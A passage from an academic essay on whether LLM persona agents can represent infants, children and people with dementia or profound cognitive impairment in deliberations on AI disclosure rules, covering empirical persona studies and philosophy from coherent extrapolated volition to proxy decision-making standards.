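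When the models answered as people with impaired vision, their answers often resembled those of outsiders. On what life is like for them in American society, the answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). On political questions, the same was true in 27 of 48 comparisons. GPT-4's answer about immigration, for example, included the line "My perspectives are rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". A blind person is more likely to discuss immigration itself than to begin with how they perceive the world, as a sighted person imagining blindness might well do.

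The pattern varied by group. Wang and colleagues found that personas of White people were consistently closer to outsiders, in 23 of 24 comparisons on the question about daily life, but personas with attention deficit disorder (ADD or ADHD) were not. Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect arises when outsiders mention a group's identity more often than its members do.

They also found that models "flatten" groups, giving answers that vary less than those of real members. Training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours typical answers. In 100 responses to a question, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five answer categories. Raising the setting that controls randomness did not solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. The near-identical answers from personas in the Korean study suggest that flattening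 persists in much newer models.

Wang and colleagues did not test children either. Their Generation Z group would have started at age 10, but participants had to be at least 18. Their explanation still gives a reason to expect problems with simulating children and some disabled people. Adults write most of the published text about nine-year-olds, as parents, teachers and novelists, and a man who uses no language writes none of the text about people like him. Alcoff's questions about who is speaking therefore apply to the training data as well as to the developer.

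Some remedies might help. Prompting with a name typical of a group often brought simulated answers for Black men and women closer to those of real Black men and women, but a name reveals little about age or disability. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on data that links each text to its author's identity. A developer could build such a dataset from children's own words, with consent, but would have to consult many children.

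### Similar participants and polite discussion

Even an accurate simulated child would join a discussion with participants that run on the same model or similar ones. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines how this affects group reasoning. It uses 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies (meetings of selected members of the public) and eleven configurations of models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the surveys without deliberating, as a control.

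The main measure is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). Before and after a discussion, participants rate statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank the available policies. For each pair of participants *i* and *j*, the index compares how similar their ratings *C* are with how similar their rankings *P* are:

DRI = 1 − (2/*n*ₚ) ∑ |ρ(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) − ρ(*P*ᵢ, *P*ⱼ)|

Here ρ is a correlation and *n*ₚ is the number of pairs. Suppose two people's ratings of statements about children's privacy have a correlation of 0.6, and their rankings of disclosure rules have a correlation of 0.4. If every pair had this same difference of 0.2, the group would score 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Two people who disagree about everything can also score well if they disagree about policy as much as they disagree about the considerations.

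Human assemblies raised their score by about 0.099. Groups of models with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.029, and their scores fell on contested topics such as Swiss healthcare reform. Yet models scored almost the same as people (2.94 versus 2.98 out of 4) on an automated measure of how respectful and well justified the discussion was. A developer who judged a simulation by reading the transcript would therefore probably miss the models' weaker results.

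The agents also started out much more alike than people do. The average distance between participants' survey answers was about 6.5 for agents and 18.8 for people. Discussion brought people's answers slightly closer together and moved the agents' answers slightly further apart.

Flechtner tried to add the missing variety in a pilot of 60 discussions. He sorted real assembly members' ratings into five viewpoints per topic and had a model write a persona for each. The agents then differed more than the human participants had, at 27.7, but their DRI score did not improve. They came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people had moved more on the policies. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it mainly shows that more varied personas do not guarantee better reasoning. A designer would need ratings from real children to use this method for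 them.

Flechtner also acknowledges that the index does not measure power, recognition or forms of communication other than argument. A nine-year-old's story about what happened after the complaint would affect the index only if it changed someone's ratings or rankings.

### Direct tests of child and disability personas

Few studies have directly tested simulated children. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (2024) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 imitate children of different ages and compared the results with real speech from CHILDES on six features of language and conversation. The models broadly followed children's development, using longer, more complex sentences and more abstract words at older ages, and repeating the caregiver less. GPT-4o was closer to real children than Llama 3 on most measures, even without examples to copy.

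This success is limited to the form of children's speech. An agent can use the vocabulary of a nine-year-old and still express the opinions of the adults who wrote its training data. The realistic voice might make those opinions harder to question. No published study appears to have compared the opinions a model expresses when imitating a child with those of real children of the same age.

Some evidence suggests that agents do not reliably keep to an assigned age. In *MatrAIx* (2026), persona agents reported an age band that matched their persona 16.3% of the time on GPT 5.5 and 16.9% on Opus 4.8, when guessing would give 16.7%. This is one result from one system, and a prompt that repeats the age might correct it. Designers should at least check that an agent simulating a child reports the age it was assigned.

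Researchers have done more work on dementia, mostly to train carers or test equipment. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) asked 14 people with expertise in dementia care to rate a simulated person with Alzheimer's disease. Over 18 sessions and 112 rated turns, they judged the behaviour moderately to highly plausible overall and noted where it became unrealistic. *DemMA* (2026) describes an agent that also simulates gestures and changes as the disease progresses. It criticizes earlier patient simulators for assuming that patients are cognitively stable, which leaves out repetition, contradictory memories and confusion about time. It reports that its agent did better than the alternatives on clinical validity and educational value.

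A simulated patient only has to behave plausibly to help a trainee nurse practise with someone who asks the same question five times. But in a deliberation, the simulated woman with dementia has to say what her companion may tell her daughter, and a specialist can find her answer plausible without knowing whether anyone with dementia would give it. Comparisons with humans can also be weak. *LETGAMES* (2026), which developed games for cognitive training, used GPT-4o to play patients with cognitive impairment, and the humans who played the same role were five healthy volunteers with doctorates.

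Evidence on intellectual disability has a similar limitation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied Persona-L, a system that creates personas of people with Down syndrome from published accounts of their lives. They interviewed ten caregivers and professionals, and concluded that stereotypes could enter through the training data, the tone of the answers and the design of the interface. Some stereotypes are flattering, such as the common description of children with Down syndrome as cheerful and affectionate, but a persona written that way might agree to any disclosure rule its carers proposed.

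Wu and colleagues also built a detector that flags stereotypes in what a persona says. It scored 99% on Down syndrome stereotypes (on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), but it had learned them largely from examples that GPT-4 generated from 30 hand-written sentences. The score therefore shows that the detector recognizes stereotypes like those its makers thought of, but not whether it would catch others that people with Down syndrome might object to.

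*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) tested whether simulated students with ADHD kept the same character over time. It warns that consistency does not show that a persona is accurate, and may make a stereotype seem more credible than it is. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) offers indirect evidence about people who find written information difficult. Its simulated patients matched real people's actions 85.4% of the time for people with more education and 72.6% for people with less.

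No comparable test appears to exist for autistic people's views, or for anyone with an impairment as severe as that of the man who uses no language.

### Surfacing arguments without representing anyone

Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use of simulated deliberation, to surface arguments and perspectives for people to examine. Their GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. They caution that they could not evaluate this use directly because their surveys recorded people's opinions but not their arguments.

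Using simulated participants to find arguments is easier to justify than using them to learn people's perspectives. Suppose a simulated participant points out that bullies can guess who complained even if the school names nobody. A developer can judge this argument by thinking about schools, regardless of its source. But to report that nine-year-olds worry about being identified, the developer needs evidence from nine-year-olds.

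In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried something similar with a real 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the discussion and generated comments from the perspectives of relevant groups that were absent. Participants and facilitators said that it started new discussions and raised valuable perspectives they had not considered, but they also found some comments too general and worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's positions. Comments could also be too general in a group discussing disclosure, for example if a simulated child said only that privacy and safety both matter.

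The developer may not need a child persona to get a wide range of arguments. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of prompting models for varied answers to three open questions. Personas based on race, gender, age or disability were never necessary to get the widest range, and miscellaneous details about a person's life usually worked better. A developer could therefore ask what might go wrong if a chatbot told a parent, a teacher or nobody, without claiming that a child is speaking. But a wide range of arguments may still omit the ones that children would raise.

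Unlike a simulated child's vote, this use can be tested. Researchers could ask a group of nine-year-olds for reasons for and against a disclosure rule, withhold the list from the model, and count how many the model produces by itself. If the children gave 20 reasons and the model produced 14 of them, the other six would be the ones the developer would have missed by not asking children. The test would still need real children, but one group's results could help developers decide how far to rely on the model for similar questions.

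Flechtner makes a compatible distinction between a tool that supports people's reasoning and a participant whose contributions carry weight of their own. The agents therefore should not vote. The developer also should not count how many agents made a point, because five agents that repeat an argument provide no more support for it than one.

### Why nobody can test a simulated infant

Testing a persona agent means comparing its statements with the person's own, which requires a record of what the person has said. *Point of Order* (2025), for example, simulates speakers at civic meetings. One of its measures is how well the model predicts real statements by the speaker that the researchers held back. Another uses a classifier trained to recognize the speaker's real statements, and counts how many of the agent's statements it classifies as the speaker's.

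The six-month-old has no view about the monitor's records, so better data would not help. For the nine-year-old, a survey of nine-year-olds would fill the gap in the data.

Researchers could compare the simulated infant with other sources, but each would change what they were testing. If they used the parents' answers, they would be testing agreement with the parents, who may not want anyone to see how long the crying goes unanswered. A paediatrician would assess the infant's interests rather than any view the infant holds. If researchers waited ten years and asked the child, the child's opinions about privacy would have formed in the meantime, partly in response to how the parents behaved. Researchers could check a model's prediction of when the infant will cry within hours, but the result would provide no evidence about disclosure.

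The man with profound cognitive impairment is in almost the same position. A model might correctly predict that he will tense when a certain care worker enters. That would be worth knowing, but it would not show what he thinks about the staff sharing the information, if he thinks anything about it. For the woman with dementia, researchers could hold back some of her old letters and test whether an agent predicts them, much as they might test a model of one patient's treatment wishes. An agent that predicts the letters well could still be bad at predicting what she says today.

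A designer could write one persona of the infant who welcomes the monitor and another who resents it, and nothing the real infant did would show which was wrong.

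## Idealizing someone who has never deliberated

A designer who cannot ask an infant about the monitor might simulate an older version of the infant. The older version would have language, knowledge and opinions about privacy, and could argue with the other participants. The designer would be idealizing the infant, which means replacing a person's actual views with those they would hold if they were better informed, more reflective or more mature. This often seems harmless with adults, since most people are glad to have a mistake corrected before they act on it. But an infant has no views to correct, so the idealized version's opinions have to come from somewhere else.

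### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Baum gives as an example of a process that cannot choose its own first participants. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a future AI far more intelligent than any person. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together".

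Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. It is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Harder questions require more extrapolation, and Yudkowsky describes three ways in which it can become unreliable:

- **Spread:** the person could come to want several different things, and nobody can predict which.
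- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict one another.
- **Distance:** the extrapolated wish is hard to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree with it, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would weigh how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where the AI could not predict what people would come to want, it would leave their options open.

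Growing up "together" means that the AI has to model how people would influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone. This makes coherent extrapolated volition similar to a simulated deliberation, except that its participants are idealized and have years to think. Yudkowsky imagines a detailed model of each person's mind, used to estimate what they would think after learning more, reflecting for a year or growing up for another 50 years. No existing system can do anything like this. A developer could tell a persona agent to speak as "the adult this infant will become", but the agent would have no model of the infant's mind.

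### The passage on infants

Yudkowsky considers an alternative in which the AI extrapolates each person's volition separately and gives everyone their own wish. He objects that this could go badly for infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, because their individual volitions might lack the moral and social complexity to include a wish for rescue as most other people understand it.

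He argues that the expectation that an infant will become a human adult exists in its genes and its parents' minds, but not in its own mind at six months. An AI guided only by the infant's mind might therefore turn it into something other than a human adult. He calls the result "autistic super-infants", a phrase that wrongly contrasts autism with becoming human. His argument doesn't need the phrase, only the premise that an infant's present wants do not point towards any particular adult life. This premise is plausible even though infants seek out faces and voices, because an infant can want company without wanting to become a certain kind of adult.

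Yudkowsky therefore prefers to start from the combined volition of humankind, which would include other people's wish that infants grow up. He also argues that a collective procedure could later let individuals go their own way, but a procedure that began with separate individuals could not become collective, so if the programmers were wrong to start with individuals, the mistake would be permanent. He does not claim to have settled the moral question, and acknowledges that a later civilization might condemn him for letting a majority overrule infants.

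He also suggests, without adopting the rule himself, that humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require everyone outside it to grow into one. A six-year-old would then have to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding where to go from there. That decision is about what kind of mind to become, which is much larger than what a chatbot may tell a teacher. The child would also live through the 12 years in between, whereas a designer who simulates the 18-year-old has to invent them.

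Starting from humankind protects the infant only as far as other people want to protect infants. The infant's own extrapolated volition would probably add little, because Yudkowsky gives less force to volitions with a wide spread, and an infant has more possible futures than almost anyone. He acknowledges that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a person who would review the predicted outcome and could stop the AI before it acted.

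### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whose volitions an extrapolation process should start from. He called this group the extrapolation base. Even the answer "everybody" leaves hard cases, and his examples include fetuses, patients with severe dementia, people who have died, people not yet born, animals and digital minds.

One option Bostrom considers is to start with the adults alive when the AI is created and let their extrapolated volition decide whether to enlarge the base. The AI might still protect people outside the base, if the adults wanted it to. But Bostrom warns that the process could serve people in the base better than those outside it. If the process acts only on broad agreement, a fairly small group could block protection for outsiders. Adrià Moret has argued that this danger extends to all sentient beings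 left out of the base.

Bostrom's option is more workable than extrapolating an infant, since every adult has at least some views to start from. But as in Baum's example of women's suffrage, the people already included decide about everyone else. Adults may well agree that monitors should report fevers, but they are less likely to agree that monitors should report parents, because many of them are parents.

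### The dilemma

The difficulty does not depend on having a superintelligent AI. It arises for any designer who wants an infant to take part in a deliberation:

1. A participant in a deliberation needs a view on the question.
2. The infant has no view about what the monitor should disclose. If the designer leaves the infant as it is, it contributes nothing.
3. To give the infant a view, the designer has to give it knowledge, language and experience, which amounts to simulating an upbringing.
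4. People's values depend partly on how they grew up.
5. Nothing about the infant singles out one upbringing, so the designer has to choose it, and with it part of the view.

The fourth step only needs to hold for the question under discussion, and it is hard to doubt that it does for disclosure. Someone whose parents came whenever they cried may see no reason for a monitor to report to anyone else, while someone whose parents did not come may wish that a nurse had known.

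Suppose, purely for illustration, that a designer simulates many adults whom the infant could become. A share *q* of them had attentive parents, and 80% of these favour a rule that the monitor reports only to parents. The others had neglectful parents, and only 10% of them favour it. The overall support is then:

Support = 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

For the same infant, support for the rule is 73% if 90% of the simulated upbringings are attentive. If half are, support falls to 45% and the rule loses.

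A designer could set *q* to match how children in the population really grow up. That is better than choosing an arbitrary figure, but it gives the most weight to the most common upbringing, and the infants who most need the monitor to report to someone else are those with an unusual one. Predicting this particular infant's upbringing would be worse, because the prediction would depend on the parents whose conduct is in question. The rule also affects how children grow up. A child who grows up with a monitor that reports everything may come to regard this as normal, and the simulated adult would then approve of the rule because they were raised under it.

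A better answer comes from Yudkowsky's requirement that the extrapolation converge. The designer could simulate very different upbringings and keep only the conclusions on which nearly all the resulting adults agree. They would probably agree that a parent should hear about a fever at once. Where they agree, the designer doesn't have to choose an upbringing. But these conclusions would hold for infants in general, so the designer could have reached them by asking what is good for infants. Where the simulated adults disagree, as they might over the record of unanswered crying, the method gives no answer.

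Philosophers of rights have met a similar problem. One theory defines a right as a protected choice, which seems to leave young children without rights because they cannot choose. H. L. A. Hart, who defended the theory, replied that representatives could choose as the children would if they were able. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* objects that it is unclear what a child would choose. It is hard enough to say what a temporarily unconscious adult would choose, and that adult, unlike an infant, has made choices before.

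A detailed enough simulation might also create the problem it was meant to solve. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that a model of a person could itself become a person, and concedes that avoiding this could bias the extrapolation or make it less accurate. If the models were people, simulating an infant's possible upbringings would mean raising a series of children inside a computer, some of them badly, to learn their views on how they turned out.

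### What the nine-year-old loses

The nine-year-old already has a view about disclosure, so idealization has a starting point. But it could also erase the child's wish for secrecy, which comes from what happened after the last complaint. An idealized version aged 30 might say that telling a teacher would have been best and that the bad months soon passed. That may be true, but the child, unlike the 30-year-old, has to walk into school the next morning.

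Designers can avoid much of this by separating knowledge from maturity, which Yudkowsky's definition combines. In his terms, the child's possible agreement to tell a counsellor is a short-distance extrapolation, because it needs only an explanation of what the counsellor would do. Designers can check it by explaining the option to real nine-year-olds and asking whether they would agree. Adding 20 years to the child's age is a much longer extrapolation, and no nine-year-old can confirm the result.

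Yudkowsky himself thinks that people should not extrapolate one another's wishes beyond the point where the other would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. He notes that society makes a dangerous exception for parents and children. That exception does not extend to a company that simulates a child's future approval, because the company, unlike a parent who overrules the child, has no duty to care for the child and will not see what happens next.

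The older person's values also may not be the child's at all. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) sets out a paradox about acquiring new values. If the new values follow from those a person already has, the person is only working out the implications of who they were. If the new values conflict with the old ones or are unrelated to them, the person changes but does not bring the change about. Callard's solution is that a change can depend on the values the person is moving towards. A child who is trying to become braver could then count the later courage as their own achievement. This solution helps real children, who can aim at becoming someone, but in a simulation the designer picks the direction without the child having aimed at anything.

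### Imagining away an impairment

Idealizing the man with profound cognitive impairment would require imagining him with the abilities he lacks. There are two ways to do this, and each results in a different person.

In one, he never had the impairment. He went to school, perhaps married, and formed ordinary opinions about medical privacy. If the real man has been impaired since birth, this version shares his genes but little of his life. The designer again has to invent an upbringing, and the resulting man has never needed an aid to interpret his sounds and movements. He would have no more experience of the disclosure question than any other adult without an impairment.

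In the other, the man as he is today suddenly gains language and understanding but keeps his memories. He could then explain why he tenses when a particular care worker enters the room. But a simulation can only include what somebody already knows about him, and nobody knows why he tenses. The model would make up whatever the simulated man said about the care worker, and the staff might believe it.

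Both versions also treat his impairment as an error to remove before anyone consults him, which is a strange way to represent someone who has a claim to take part because he lives with that impairment. For the woman with dementia, a designer could instead try to reconstruct her earlier opinions, although these may conflict with her wishes today.

### Railton's ideal advisor

Peter Railton's account of what is good for a person avoids much of this trouble by keeping the idealized person and the actual one apart. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) starts with an actual individual, A, and imagines a second version, A+, who has full powers of reasoning and imagination and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. A+ says what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual condition, rather than what he wants for himself. Philosophers often call this second version an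 ideal advisor.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He does not realize that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that milk would make the dehydration worse and how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, but he would still want Lonnie to want the clear liquids. What Lonnie-Plus would like to drink himself does not matter. He may want things for Lonnie that he has no use for himself. For example, he already knows everything, but he might want Lonnie to have more information.

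Changing the question helps with all three people. The nine-year-old's advisor would know how the bullies behave and how frightened the child is, and would have to recommend something for a frightened nine-year-old. The man's advisor would understand language, but would be choosing for a man who does not. He would consider that the man cannot correct a mistaken report, and might want the aid to inform someone other than the care worker who makes the man tense. The infant's advisor would want a parent to learn of the fever, and could conclude this without having grown up in any particular home.

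However, the advisor describes the person's interests, not the person's view. Facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings make something good for him, and they also explain why the advisor would recommend it. Railton is explicit that the advisor's opinion does not make it good. A doctor could learn those facts by examining Lonnie, without simulating Lonnie-Plus. Similarly, a designer who wants to know what is good for the infant needs evidence about fevers, neglect and what happens after a report, and having a persona agent state the conclusion in the first person does not add to that evidence.

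The account is also less definite for infants than for Lonnie. Railton hopes that large changes in a person's beliefs would produce fairly definite changes in their desires, as small ones do, but he calls the assumptions behind this "big" ifs. Lonnie-Plus can begin with Lonnie's wish to feel better. The infant wants food, warmth and company, and full information can show which rule would secure them. How information alone could turn these wants into a preference about who may read a record of the infant's first year is much less clear. Railton accepts that several answers may be equally good for a person, in which case somebody else has to choose among them.

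### Rosati's objection

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that an advisor of this kind may have no authority over the person and may not be possible. Kurt Norlin (1995) sets out both arguments in a review.

Her argument about authority is that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. The advisor, an imaginary version of the person who fully understands every option, needs emotional capacities that the person may lack. For example, someone who bluntly lists friends' faults may have no empathy for them. That person's advisor must feel empathy to understand the friends' discomfort, and may therefore want the person to stop, but the person has no reason to be moved by the advisor's wish. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them loves it.

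The man's advisor differs from him far more than this. The advisor can care about dignity and medical confidentiality, but as far as anyone can tell, the man cannot. Suppose strangers watch recordings of staff washing him, he never notices, and the staff treat him no differently. If something can be good or bad for him in itself only when he can care about it, the watching does not harm him, although it may still be wrong. Sarch (2010) rejects that condition and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. If he is right, privacy might be good for the man even though he could never value it.

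The dispute matters less for deciding what to do about the care worker who makes him tense. If the care worker is hurting him, he cares about the pain whichever side is right, and both sides can agree that someone should find out whether that is happening. The dispute matters more for deciding how many other people may see the recordings.

Rosati's argument about possibility concerns very different lives. She argues that to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity, the advisor has to appreciate both from the inside, and each requires being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could be both sorts would have no stable personality from which to prefer either life. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. This seems fair for the lives of two adults. The man's case is harder, because his advisor has to appreciate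 a life without language while having the concepts needed to compare disclosure rules.

Norlin adds that both arguments are aimed at advisors who know everything, and that Rosati might accept a weaker standard, under which the person knows everything they are capable of knowing. This standard suits the nine-year-old well, because a hearing with a clear explanation would come close to meeting it. It would also help the woman with dementia on a good day. But the infant and the man are capable of knowing almost nothing about disclosure, so the weaker standard again leaves them with no view to contribute, while full knowledge would give them a view that was really someone else's.

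### The right to an open future

If nobody can say what an infant would decide, one response is to leave as much as possible for the infant to decide later. Joel Feinberg, a legal and political philosopher, gave a reason for this in his 1980 essay on the child's right to an open future. Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg thought children have "rights-in-trust", adult rights of choice that others must save for them until they can use them. For example, somebody who cut off a two-month-old's legs would already have violated the child's right to walk down the pavement, even though the child cannot walk yet. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes these as rights "in escrow", which a trustee protects partly against the children themselves and presumably against their parents too.

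This suggests that a simulated adult's approval does not give a designer permission to settle something the real adult could settle. For example, in 18 years the person might want to read the monitor's record of unanswered crying, or might wish nobody had ever kept it. If the company deletes the record, the person can't read it, and if the company publishes it, the person can't have it erased. A sealed copy that the grown child can open or destroy preserves most of both options, although someone could still leak it and the parents may object to its existence.

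Millum doubts that the right exists in a form that can guide such decisions. He distinguishes three readings. On the strong reading, parents and others must keep open, as far as feasible, every option that an adult's rights would protect. The moderate reading protects some reasonable range of skills and options, and the weak reading protects only the child's developing capacity to make choices. Millum argues that Feinberg's reasoning leads to the strong reading, because Feinberg offers no principle for favouring some options over others.

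He then argues that the example of cutting off a child's legs does not show that there is a separate right to future options, because the act violates the child's present right not to be injured. The injury also removes a capacity, and a right to keep a capacity is not a right to every opportunity to use it. The right to own property, for instance, does not entitle anyone to a particular house.

Millum also denies that if others may not make a choice for the future adult, they may not make it for the child now. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide at the time. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A child who is not yet autonomous has made no decision to respect. In another article, *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that wherever claims about an open future are justified,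 the child's interests or other uncontroversial rights can justify them.

These objections succeed against a right to as many options as possible, which no disclosure rule could satisfy. They don't rule out a more modest principle based on the child's interests. People generally benefit from making important decisions about their own lives, so when waiting would do a child little harm, a designer should choose a rule that the child can later undo. Yudkowsky similarly advises leaving options open where extrapolated wishes diverge, though he doesn't mention rights.

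The principle works better for records than for warnings. A nurse who has been warned that an infant's crying goes unanswered can't unlearn it. But if the monitor sends no warning and the neglect continues, the infant may lose far more, including some of the capacities that even the weak reading protects. Similarly, telling a parent the nine-year-old's secret is irreversible, but so is another year of bullying. When either choice would permanently rule out some options, somebody has to decide which loss would be worse for the child.

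Feinberg's right also belongs only to children expected to become autonomous. The man with profound cognitive impairment will never open a sealed record or overturn a rule others made for him, so nobody can justify postponing a decision by saying he will make it later.

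## What a guardian should say, and how accurate guardians are

The man with profound cognitive impairment will never be able to decide who should be told that a care worker makes him tense, so someone else has to speak for him. His guardian could try to report what he would have wanted, what would be good for him, or what his reactions seem to mean. Doctors and courts face the same choice when patients cannot decide about treatment, and much of the theory and evidence about proxies comes from medicine.

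### Three standards for a proxy

Under substituted judgment, a proxy makes the decision the person would have made in the present circumstances if able. Under best interests, the proxy chooses what is best for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the usual order of priority in medical law. A proxy should follow any advance directive, which is a set of instructions the person left while still able to decide. If there is none, the proxy should use substituted judgment, reconstructing the person's decision from past choices and values. The proxy should turn to best interests only when too little is known about those choices and values.

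The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities set a newer standard in *General comment No. 1* (2014). Under it, when significant efforts have failed to establish what an adult wants, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests. The proxy works out what the person most probably wants from what they have said, done or shown.

Suppose the daughter of the woman with dementia has to say whether an AI companion may report to families. She would have a different task under each standard.

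| Standard | What the daughter tries to state | What she needs to know | When the standard fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | What her mother would have decided before the dementia | Her mother's past decisions and values | The person never had values that bear on the question |
| Best interests | What is best for her mother now | The effects of reports on her mother's safety, relationships and peace of mind | People disagree about what is good for her |
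| Best interpretation | What her mother most probably wants | Her mother's words, habits, reactions and history | Nothing the person has expressed bears on the question |

Proxies have often applied the best interests standard by asking what a "reasonable" person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the standard does not require this, because what is best for someone can depend on that person's own attachments. If the daughter knows that her mother feels humiliated when relatives discuss her, that humiliation counts against reporting under this standard too.

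### People who were never able to decide

Substituted judgment suits the woman with dementia, who made decisions about her privacy for decades. But it gives a guardian nothing to work from when the person has never been able to make such decisions. Asking what the man would have decided if he were able raises the same problem as idealizing him.

The nine-year-old is a less obvious case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a child may be unable to weigh a complicated medical choice and still have the "starting points" of a decision, such as a love of painting that one treatment would threaten. A proxy should then reconstruct the child's point of view as part of working out the child's interests. But these starting points don't decide the question, because a child may not realize that one thing they value would destroy others. The wish to keep the bullying secret could be an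 example, if secrecy prolongs the fear of going to school. A guardian should report the wish and the reason for it before arguing about which rule would serve the child best.

An infant lacks even these starting points, so the guardian can rely only on a general idea of what is good for infants. The man has some, since he reacts to people and situations, but his reactions hardly bear on the disclosure rule.

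### What General Comment No. 1 rejects

The disability committee's standard is part of its reading of Article 12 of the CRPD, which concerns equal recognition before the law and is unrelated to Article 12 of the CRC. The committee defines legal capacity as the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them in ways the law recognizes. It distinguishes this from mental capacity, which is skill in making decisions and varies between people and with circumstances. The committee holds that a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, never justifies taking away legal capacity.

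It describes three ways in which states do this: by a person's diagnosis, by the bad consequences of a person's decision, or by a test of whether the person can understand and weigh information. The committee objects to the test, although it sounds the fairest, because states apply it in a way that discriminates against disabled people and because it depends on the presumption that the inner workings of the mind can be measured.

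Guardianship is the main example of what the committee calls substitute decision-making. Such a system removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for one decision, lets someone else appoint the decision maker, and bases decisions on the person's supposed best interests. The committee wants states to abolish these systems, and says that offering support while keeping them is not enough.

In supported decision-making, the disabled person keeps the right to decide and chooses people to help with understanding the options or communicating a choice. The person can refuse the help or end it at any time. Others must be able to challenge a supporter who seems to be ignoring the person's wishes. The committee also wants safeguards against undue influence, and it treats signs of fear in the person's dealings with the supporter as one indication of it. If the care worker who makes the man tense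 also interpreted his wishes, his tensing would be a reason to find another interpreter.

The committee also says that substitute decision makers usually gain access to a wide range of information about the person, which may violate the person's right to privacy. An AI aid that reported everything to a guardian would greatly extend that access.

The committee rejects best interests only for adults. For disabled children, it keeps the CRC's combination of best interests and due weight. The new standard therefore changes what a guardian should say for the man and the woman, but not for the infant or the nine-year-old.

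Critics object that the standard fails adults who have no discernible preferences, because the guardian has nothing to interpret. The man's tensing might mean that he fears the care worker, or that this worker lifts him in a way that hurts, and careful observation could show which. But nothing he does supports one rule over another on whether the night staff may see the record. A guardian who has to answer anyway will fall back on what seems good for him, which is in effect the best-interests standard. That judgement may also be harder to challenge, because the guardian presents it as the man's wish.

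The committee's defenders can reply that carers have often given up on interpretation too early. The committee insists that people should receive support even if very few others understand how they communicate. This is a good reason for guardians to look hard for preferences before concluding that there are none, but it does not tell them what to say if they find none. A designer could ask guardians to say which of their statements are interpretation and which are their own judgment. The man's guardian might report that he tenses, infer that he is afraid, and then say that limiting the record to two senior staff is their own judgment of what is best for him.

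### Earlier values or present wishes

The woman with dementia is difficult to represent because there is too much evidence, and some of it conflicts. The best-known dispute about such conflicts concerns Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student described as "one of the happiest people I have known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, discusses a version in which Margo catches pneumonia that will kill her if untreated, and she says that she enjoys her life and wants the treatment.

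Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values come about. Critical interests can still matter after a person stops caring about them. For example, it makes sense to preserve a boat for the sake of the dead sailor who loved it. Dworkin also argues that autonomy includes the right to bind one's future self, which he calls precedent autonomy. In his view, Margo can no longer act from a coherent sense of who she is, so her present wishes cannot cancel a decision she made when she could.

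The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser would treat the pneumonia. She argues that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so there is no point in serving interests that have passed. She also argues that healthy people sign directives knowing little about life with dementia, which is often less miserable than they expect. She has also appealed to the theory that a drastic enough psychological change produces a different person, and that the earlier person has no authority over the later one.

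Dresser's point about ignorance seems the strongest, because it is a reason to doubt a directive even if Dworkin is right about whose interests count. The argument about identity is hard to apply to the woman with the AI companion, because she still turns to her daughter when she is frightened.

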